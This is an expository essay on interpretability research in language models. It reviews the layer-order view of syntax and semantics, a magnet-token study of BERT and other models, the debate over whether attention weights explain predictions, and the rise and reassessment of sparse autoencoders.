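*I have been poking around with LLMs, and I found some results*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports on semantic information in two Llama models. In the smaller model, which has 28 layers, the meanings of single items in short texts were clearest in layers 2 to 7. Relations between two items were clearest in layers 8 to 12, and analogies among four items were clearest in layers 10 to 15.

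This supports a progression from simple to abstract, but it fits the layer-order view badly. The meaning of single items is clearest in the lowest quarter of the network, and even the range for analogies ends near the middle. The more abstract tasks also involve more items, so a layer that combines more of the text would do better on them for that reason alone. Consistent with this explanation, the post reports an exception in which deep layers also represented simple two-item relations from earlier in a long text. Its author suggests that these layers compress local information whether or not it is abstract.

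### Magnetic tokens

In September 2026, *Some Tokens Behave like Magnets*, by Andrew Liu, Devan Srinivasan and Gerald Penn, revived the layer-order view. Penn had also co-written the 2022 re-analysis that called the pipeline claim inconclusive. The two papers are compatible, since the earlier one objected to the evidence from probes and the new one offers evidence that doesn't depend on probes.

Liu, Srinivasan and Penn measured the lengths of hidden states as well as their directions. To test whether a token is a magnet at some layer, they take its hidden state *u* and calculate the cosine similarity between *u* and the hidden state $v_j$ of every token in the passage. They then fit a straight line that predicts each hidden state's length from its similarity to *u*:

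$$\lVert v_j \rVert \approx a + b\,\cos(u, v_j), \qquad \text{strength of } u = \mathrm{sign}(b)\cdot R^2$$

$R^2$ is the share of the variation in length that the line explains. Suppose three tokens have similarities to *u* of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 and lengths of 4, 6 and 8. The line fits perfectly and slopes downward, so *u* has a strength of −1. A token with a negative strength is a repelling magnet, because vectors that point in its direction are short, and a token with a positive strength is an attracting magnet.

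They applied this to 100 passages of about 200 words in BERT, GPT-2, Qwen2.5-3B, Gemma3-1B and Llama3.2-3B. Because the last four process text only from left to right, the researchers gave them each passage twice in a row and measured only the second copy, whose tokens could draw on the whole passage.

In the early layers of all five models, repelling magnets tended to be function words, such as "the", "was" and "of". The correlation between a token's magnet strength and whether it was a function word or a content word reached about 0.8, then declined with depth. In the middle layers the balance between repelling and attracting magnets shifted, after which the models differed. Gemma switched back and forth several times, while GPT-2 and Qwen had mostly repelling magnets through most of their layers.

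The study defines a "magnet" by a correlation, which doesn't show that "the" shortens the vectors around it. If function words simply have short hidden states that point in similar directions, each will count as a repelling magnet because it resembles the others. The calculation also compares the tested token with itself, giving a similarity of exactly 1, which makes a short vector more likely to count as repelling. Function words are also the most common words in English, and the study doesn't compare them with equally common content words. A model that separates frequent words from rare ones in its first layers would not necessarily be processing syntax there.

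### Removing the magnets from BERT

To test whether magnets matter for processing, the researchers trained one copy of BERT to tag parts of speech and another to classify reviews as positive or negative. They then replaced the hidden states of all strong magnets ($R^2$ above 0.5) with zeros at one layer. They did this to repelling magnets in layers 1 to 3 and to attracting magnets in layers 10 to 12. As a baseline, they zeroed the hidden states of an equal number of random tokens. The table gives accuracies in percent.

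| Layer | Tagging, random tokens | Tagging, magnets | Sentiment, random tokens | Sentiment, magnets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 74.0 | 6.8 | 77.9 | 61.1 |
| 2 | 78.5 | 11.3 | 83.8 | 80.8 |
| 3 | 85.8 | 42.7 | 89.6 | 81.8 |
| 10 | 94.9 | 94.9 | 91.7 | 85.1 |
| 11 | 94.9 | 94.9 | 91.0 | 76.3 |
| 12 | 92.9 | 90.2 | 90.4 | 69.6 |

In their abstract, Liu, Srinivasan and Penn write that removing early magnets cuts tagging accuracy from 91% to below 10% but spares semantic tasks, and that removing late magnets does the reverse. Tagging accuracy fell below 10% only when magnets were removed at layer 1. The 91% starting figure also looks wrong. They report accuracies of 91.5% for tagging and 94.9% for sentiment in the unmodified model, but tagging scored 94.9% in several of the altered runs, so the two numbers are probably swapped.

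A tagger has to label every token, including the ones that the researchers zeroed. Could the loss of those tokens explain the collapse by itself? Suppose that every zeroed token gets a wrong tag and all the others are unaffected. If *f* is the share of tokens zeroed, then

$$\text{accuracy} = 94.9\% \times (1 - f)$$

An accuracy of 6.8% would require *f* to be 93%. The researchers don't report how many tokens they zeroed, but a share that large is hard to believe, because zeroing the same number at random left accuracy at 74%. Function words are also easier to guess from context than most words, so zeroing them should do less direct damage than zeroing random tokens. The direct loss must account for some of the drop, but most of it must come from errors on tokens that weren't zeroed.

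Losing syntax alone would not cause so many errors. In the earlier study of translation systems, giving each word its most frequent tag, without using syntax, was right about 92% of the time. A tagger that had lost only its syntactic information should still get most of the untouched words right. At 6.8%, this tagger was probably doing worse than if it had given every token the most common tag. The change seems to have disrupted it much more generally, as deleting the first layer did in the GPT-2 and Pythia models.

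BERT's special tokens may be part of the reason. BERT adds one at the start and one at the end of each sentence, and the researchers include them when they look for magnets. If these tokens are often strong magnets, the magnet condition removes them regularly, while the random condition removes them only occasionally. It would help to know the accuracy on the untouched words and to have a baseline that zeroes function words that aren't strong magnets.

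Removing early magnets at layer 1 also hurt the sentiment model, whose score fell from 91.5% to 61.1%. Guessing between positive and negative would score about 50%, so the model lost almost three-quarters of its advantage over chance. Layer 2 is much better evidence, because removing magnets there lowered the sentiment model's score by only three points more than removing random tokens did, while it lowered the tagger's by 67 points more.

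But the two tasks differ in format as well as content. Sentiment analysis assigns one label to a whole text, which a few words such as "amazing" can determine, while tagging assigns a label to every word. A semantic task that also labels each word would make a fairer comparison. Liu and colleagues compared such pairs in 2019 and found that performance on the syntactic and semantic versions peaked at almost the same layers.

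The late-layer results also have problems. At layers 10 and 11, tagging accuracy was 94.90% in all four runs. Zeroing random tokens there should have caused at least a few errors, since BERT has only one or two layers left to compensate. The most likely explanation is that the tagging model had few or no strong attracting magnets at those layers, so there was almost nothing to remove. If so, the results don't show that tagging can do without late magnets.

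A BERT sentiment classifier normally uses only the special token at the start of the text. If this one did too, and the researchers zeroed the output of layer 12, then zeroing ordinary words at that layer couldn't affect the answer. The fall to 69.6% would have to come from texts in which the special token was itself a magnet, so we could learn little about meaning from it.

The researchers also examined a third model, trained to find the answer to a question in a passage, without removing anything from it. In layers 9 to 12, the answer tokens were much more repelling than the rest, and at layer 12 this was true almost without exception. The model had been trained to mark the start and end of the answer from its last hidden states, so some difference is expected there. The researchers decided against zeroing the answer tokens because, if the model then failed, the cause might be the loss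 of the tokens themselves rather than the loss of their magnetism. The same objection applies to part-of-speech tagging, in which every word is an answer token.

### Steps in sequence in newer models

The magnet study did not intervene on its four other models. *Internal Chain-of-Thought* (2025) intervenes on newer models, four of them with three to eight billion weights, but to study a different kind of order. Each of its 15 tasks combines two steps, typically recalling a fact and then transforming it, such as naming a country's capital and writing the name backwards. The researchers cut off the model's access to the context from a chosen layer upward, and also copied hidden states from one task into another. They found the models pick up the two steps at different depths.

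They also conclude that the models carry out the steps in order across the layers. The interventions support only the first claim. The evidence for the order comes from the logit lens, which shows only when each result becomes readable as an output word.

The task itself also imposes this order, because a model can't reverse a name it hasn't yet recalled. A different task could use the same layers for something else. The researchers acknowledge that they chose tasks with clearly different steps, which probably pushed the steps further apart in the network. Syntax and meaning are harder to separate in an ordinary sentence. In "Maria sold her car in Boston", for example, choosing what "in Boston" modifies already requires some idea of what the sentence means.

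## How researchers adopted and dropped other explanations of neural networks

Researchers quickly adopted several simple accounts of neural networks and later qualified them. These include the layer-order view and knowledge neurons. Attention weights and sparse autoencoders are two larger cases, with histories detailed enough to compare with that of the layer-order view.

### Attention weights as explanations

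Before transformers became standard, engineers often added a single attention layer to an LSTM that classified texts. The LSTM produced a hidden state for each word, attention gave each hidden state a weight, and the classifier used the weighted average. Anyone could color the words by weight and treat the highest-weighted words as the reasons for the decision. If the network classified a film review as negative and gave "waste" the largest weight, "waste" seemed to be the reason. Unlike a probe, this explanation needed no labels and no extra training. In 2016 Jiwei Li, Will Monroe and Dan Jurafsky wrote that "Attention provides an important way to explain the workings of neural models".

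In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) said they knew of no formal test of the assumption that attention weights explain a model's predictions, although one of them had relied on it himself. They argued that if the weights explain a prediction, they should agree with other measures of a word's importance, and very different weights should lead to a different prediction.

For the first test, Jain and Wallace ranked words by how sensitive the prediction was to each one and compared this ranking with the attention weights, using Kendall's τ. With the LSTM, agreement averaged 0.37 on film reviews and about 0.1 on forum posts about hockey and baseball. With a simpler network, where a word's vector contained nothing about its neighbors, agreement averaged about 0.65 on both. They suspected that the LSTM caused the low agreement, because its hidden state for one word can carry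 information from the whole text.

For the second test, they searched for attention weights that differed as much as possible from the originals but changed the prediction by no more than 0.01, and they often found them. In one negative review, they shifted the attention from "waste" to "was", and the network's score stayed the same. Detecting diabetes in hospital notes was an exception. A few words identify the positive cases there, and changing the weights did change the prediction.

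Six months later, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the first experiment and disputed the second. Jain and Wallace had adjusted the weights separately for each text, so no trained network had ever produced them. An average film review in the data has 179 words, which gives the search 179 numbers to adjust and only one output to preserve. Wiegreffe and Pinter thought a fair rival had to be a whole network that had learned to attend differently, so they trained one to minimize

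$$\mathcal{L} = \mathrm{TVD}(\hat{y}_a, \hat{y}_b) - \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\alpha_a \,\|\, \alpha_b)$$

Here $\hat{y}_a$ and $\hat{y}_b$ are the predictions of the new network (the adversary) and the original, and $\alpha_a$ and $\alpha_b$ are their attention weights. TVD measures how far the predictions differ, KL measures how far the weights differ, and λ sets how much the second difference counts. The adversary therefore learns to make the same predictions while attending to different words.

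They found such adversaries for all four datasets they tried, although the weights couldn't be changed as much as the earlier search had suggested. They then gave each network's weights to a simpler classifier that processes each word separately. If the weights reflect which words matter, they should help this classifier too. The table shows F1 scores out of 100.

| Task | LSTM, learned weights | LSTM, equal weights | Simple classifier, equal weights | Simple classifier, LSTM's weights | Simple classifier, adversary's weights |
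|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 77.5 | 70.6 | 40.4 | 75.3 | 50.3 |
| Type of anemia | 93.8 | 89.9 | 87.3 | 93.1 | 93.2 |
| Film reviews | 90.2 | 87.9 | 86.3 | 90.5 | 70.0 |
| Single sentences from reviews | 83.1 | 82.2 | 81.2 | 82.4 | 59.2 |

The original weights helped on every task, so they carry information about which words matter. The adversary's weights made results much worse on both kinds of review. Yet the adversary itself still scored 90.5 on full reviews, presumably because its LSTM had copied information about words like "waste" into the hidden states of the words it attended to. If so, the weight on a word like "was" applies to a hidden state that summarizes the text.

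Giving the LSTM equal attention weights lowered its score by less than one point on two news-topic tasks from the original study. Wiegreffe and Pinter dropped both tasks, writing that "attention is not explanation if you don't need it". They concluded that attention's status as an explanation depends on whether an explanation must be faithful to how the network works or only plausible to a reader. They added that their own adversarial models are a reason for caution for anyone who wants the one faithful account.

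Three years later, researchers still had not settled whether attention weights explain a model's predictions. Bibal, Cardon and colleagues reviewed the debate in *Is Attention Explanation?* (2022) and found that the answer depended on the task. The weights explained little when a model classified a single text, but altering them substantially reduced performance in translation and in comparing two sentences. Some later work also undermined the one experiment that both sides had accepted, which showed that attention disagreed with standard measures of word importance. A 2021 comparison found that those measures barely agreed with one another, so their disagreement with attention is weaker evidence than it seemed. Others, including Jasmijn Bastings and Katja Filippova in *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020), asked why anyone should use attention for this purpose when researchers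 already had methods designed to measure the importance of input words.

*Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) judged that the debate "did not conclusively prove or disprove" the case for attention, and *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (2026) still calls it contested. The second paper notes that the original studies mostly tested classifiers, whereas it intervenes on attention in GPT-style models. So the claim was narrowed, then partly abandoned as the LSTM classifiers it concerned went out of use. Researchers still publish attention patterns, but according to Saphra and Wiegreffe's *Mechanistic?* (2024), they now check them with interventions more often.

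### Sparse autoencoders

A single neuron in a language model often responds to several unrelated things, which makes it hard to label neurons one by one. A sparse autoencoder tries to get around this by rewriting a hidden state *h* as a much longer list of features, nearly all of them zero:

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_e h + b_e), \qquad \hat{h} = W_d f + b_d, \qquad \text{loss} = \lVert h - \hat{h}\rVert^2 + \beta \sum_i f_i$$

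The list of features is *f*, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The vector $\hat{h}$ is the hidden state rebuilt from the features, and the *W*s and *b*s are trained weights. The first part of the loss penalizes poor reconstruction, and the second penalizes active features, so the autoencoder learns to use few at a time. Researchers then look at the texts that activate a feature most strongly and try to name it.

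Because the method needs no labels, it might find concepts that nobody had thought to probe for. Researchers hoped most of all for a complete and accurate inventory of a model's concepts, which safety researchers could search for signs of deception. Enthusiasm spread fast after Anthropic published promising results in 2023, and Saphra and Wiegreffe list eleven follow-ups from 2024 alone. By the middle of that year, researchers were extracting features from models with billions of weights, according to Barez and colleagues.

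It was harder to tell whether the features were right, since there is no known list of a language model's concepts to check them against. Researchers commonly replaced a hidden state with its reconstruction and measured how much worse the model's predictions became. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) warned that this check could be far too lenient when the result is compared with setting the hidden state to zero, which does so much damage that even a very poor reconstruction scores well.

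Early in 2025, tests of whether sparse autoencoders were useful changed researchers' minds. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) tested whether their features helped probes in difficult conditions, where an inventory of concepts ought to be an advantage. The features sometimes helped on individual datasets, but adding them to a set of ordinary methods brought no consistent gain. In a blog post, *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, the researchers wrote that they had really wanted sparse autoencoders to win and were discouraged that promising results kept disappearing once they looked hard for a strong baseline.

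In March 2025, a Google DeepMind team that had released a large public set of sparse autoencoders announced that it was giving research on them lower priority. In *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders on Downstream Tasks and Deprioritising SAE Research*, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues trained classifiers to detect harmful requests to Google's Gemma 2 9B model. They tested the classifiers on new datasets and on jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training) that were not used in training. They had expected classifiers based on the autoencoders' features to perform best, because a classifier that uses only a few meaningful concepts should be less likely to rely on coincidental patterns in the training data.

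An ordinary linear probe on the hidden states was nearly perfect, even on the new data. A classifier using a single autoencoder feature couldn't fit the training examples. One using about 20 features could, but it did distinctly worse than the linear probe on the new data, and retraining the autoencoder on chat transcripts closed only about half of the gap. The features did help the team notice formatting differences between its harmful and harmless examples, although simpler methods can find such flaws too.

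Marks, who had used sparse autoencoders to remove a gender cue from a classifier, objected that this was the wrong test. He argued that even a perfect inventory of concepts might not make a better detector, because the experiment tests whether classifiers generalize better when they rely on few concepts. This is a good objection to the result with 20 features, but it doesn't apply to another result in the same post, in which a linear probe with no limit on what it used also did worse on the reconstructed hidden states than on the originals. The autoencoder must have lost some of the relevant information. Marks had come to treat the features as a kind of "fancy clustering", and he agreed that people who had hoped for a complete inventory should change their minds.

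Smith and colleagues based their decision on several failures, including other researchers' failed attempts to steer models and to remove knowledge from them. They stressed that they didn't consider the method useless, but suspected the field had invested too much in it.

Most evidence since then has pointed the same way. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) used artificial data whose true features were known. Three of four leading designs found only 7% to 9% of those features while accounting for about 71% of the variation in the data, so a sparse autoencoder can reconstruct data well without finding the right features. Artificial data may differ from real hidden states, however. *Size Doesn't Matter* (2026) lists other simple methods that match or beat sparse autoencoders: prompting steers models better, and plain neurons work equally well for tracing circuits, the groups of components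 behind a behavior. Yet the paper also proposes a new kind of sparse autoencoder and notes that the Qwen team released its own set of them in 2026.

In late 2026, sparse autoencoders are widely used, but researchers expect less of them. *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (2026) uses them to analyze training, and *SAEPO* (2026) uses them to assign credit during reinforcement learning. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) reports redundant features and features with several meanings, the problem the method was supposed to solve. In about two years, researchers went from treating the features as a possible inventory of a model's concepts to using them to generate hypotheses.

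### Two research communities

Saphra and Wiegreffe argue that interpretability researchers keep repeating the same debates, such as whether a correlation inside a model is evidence of a cause. They connect this repetition to a split in the field.

One community grew out of language processing and began publishing studies of linguistic structure in networks around 2016. It started the BlackboxNLP workshop in 2018 and gained its own track at a major conference in 2020. The disputes over probes and attention took place within this community. The other community began by studying image networks. Chris Olah coined the term "mechanistic interpretability" in 2020 to distinguish his work from methods that highlight important pixels, and the group around him turned to language models in 2021. Many people joined from outside language processing, often because they feared AI could threaten human survival.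 Until mid-2023 they shared most of their work on blogs, forums and chat servers, where many language-processing researchers never saw it.

Popular guides for newcomers started their reading lists with work from 2021 or 2022, after most of the probing debate. One guide credited Meng and colleagues' 2022 paper with copying hidden states between runs, though two groups had applied the technique to neural networks in 2020. In 2023 Jacob Andreas, a language-processing researcher, joked about the time of year "when we reinvent probing again". *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) also reports mechanistic researchers' reply that their detailed explanations gave deeper insight than the older work. But in October 2024, months before the negative results, Saphra and Wiegreffe wrote that many criticisms of probes, including the lack of causal evidence, also applied to sparse autoencoders.

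The split between research communities can't explain everything. The attention dispute took place largely within language processing, yet Bibal and colleagues found that papers on it often failed to cite one another, even within the same specialty. The main critics of the layer-order view also came from the same community as its supporters. The communities have since moved closer together. Barez's co-authors on the 2026 survey include Naomi Saphra; Yanai Elazar, who led the work on amnesic probing; and Hassan Sajjad, who co-wrote the early studies of translation encoders.

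### How other researchers use interpretability findings

If most readers cite a finding without testing it, criticism of it may take long to reach them. Mosbach, Gautam and colleagues provide the best figures on this in *From Insights to Actions* (2024). They built a citation network of 185,384 papers around two leading language-processing conferences from 2018 to 2023, and surveyed 138 people, 61% of whom did not work on interpretability.

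Most citations to interpretability papers came from outside the specialty. Researchers cited the influential ones most often as background, less often for their methods and least often to compare results. Highly cited papers on other subjects were cited mainly for their methods, which is unsurprising because many of them introduce a dataset or a model. Researchers who use a dataset will probably notice if it is faulty, but mentioning in an introduction that lower layers handle syntax doesn't test the claim. This fits the way the layer claim spread, though the citation figures don't track any particular claim.

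The survey suggests that interpretability research often influences people by changing how they think about models. Among respondents who don't specialize in it, 65% said it had changed their view of what models can and can't do, and 60% said it had given them research ideas. Most respondents thought recent progress in language processing would have been slower without it, but not impossible. Those who knew the work best rated its effect on progress lower than the others did.

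Some of the influence of interpretability research is more practical. Mosbach and colleagues examined 456 papers from outside the field that drew heavily on one of its ten most cited works, and more than a third of them proposed a new method. But 28 of the 50 most cited papers on other subjects showed no strong influence from any interpretability paper.

These figures underrepresent the mechanistic community, because the network started from conferences where that community seldom published and left out its blogs and forums. A classifier with an F1 of only 0.61 sorted most papers by subject, although it did better at recognizing interpretability papers. The survey respondents were volunteers, and 41% were doctoral students.

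### The case for calling this normal science

On a more favorable reading, researchers in all three histories proposed a simple hypothesis, others found better ways to test it, and the field learned something. Much supports this reading. The layer-order view led to control tasks, description-length probing and several kinds of intervention, which are useful whether or not models process syntax first. The attention dispute led to new ways of training networks so that their attention weights reflect the input more faithfully. When sparse autoencoders did badly at removing knowledge from models, other researchers turned that experiment into a standard benchmark.

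The critics also often had a stake in the idea. John Hewitt published the structural probe and control tasks in the same year. One of the two critics of attention had promoted it, and the DeepMind team had trained and released the autoencoders it reported on. So many researchers were willing to test their own work that the field was probably not just following fashion.

This reading doesn't explain why such simple comparisons came so late. Setting all attention weights equal takes almost no effort. Linear probes existed before the sparse autoencoders they outperformed, and researchers could have tried random labels on the first probes in 2016. In each case the test was possible years before anyone ran it, and in the meantime others built on the untested claim. Perhaps nobody looks for the best baseline against an idea until enough people care about it. That is probably true of attention,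 but it is less convincing for sparse autoencoders, because by then researchers had already been through the dispute over probes.

### What three cases can't establish

These three cases can't show how often interpretability researchers adopt explanations too early. They are well documented because people argued about them. The comparison leaves out explanations that held up without much argument and ones that people quietly forgot.

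All three ideas were simple and easy to illustrate and try, but this comparison can't show whether those qualities made them popular, because it doesn't include equally simple ideas that never caught on. The cases also aren't independent. They share researchers, models and conferences, and the people who tested sparse autoencoders knew how earlier disputes had gone.

Even the durations are uncertain. The attention claim went untested for three years if it began with the 2016 statement, and for longer if it began with the first attention models for translation. Neither the attention claim nor the layer-order view has an end date, because papers published in 2026 still treat the attention claim as contested and the layer-order view as established.
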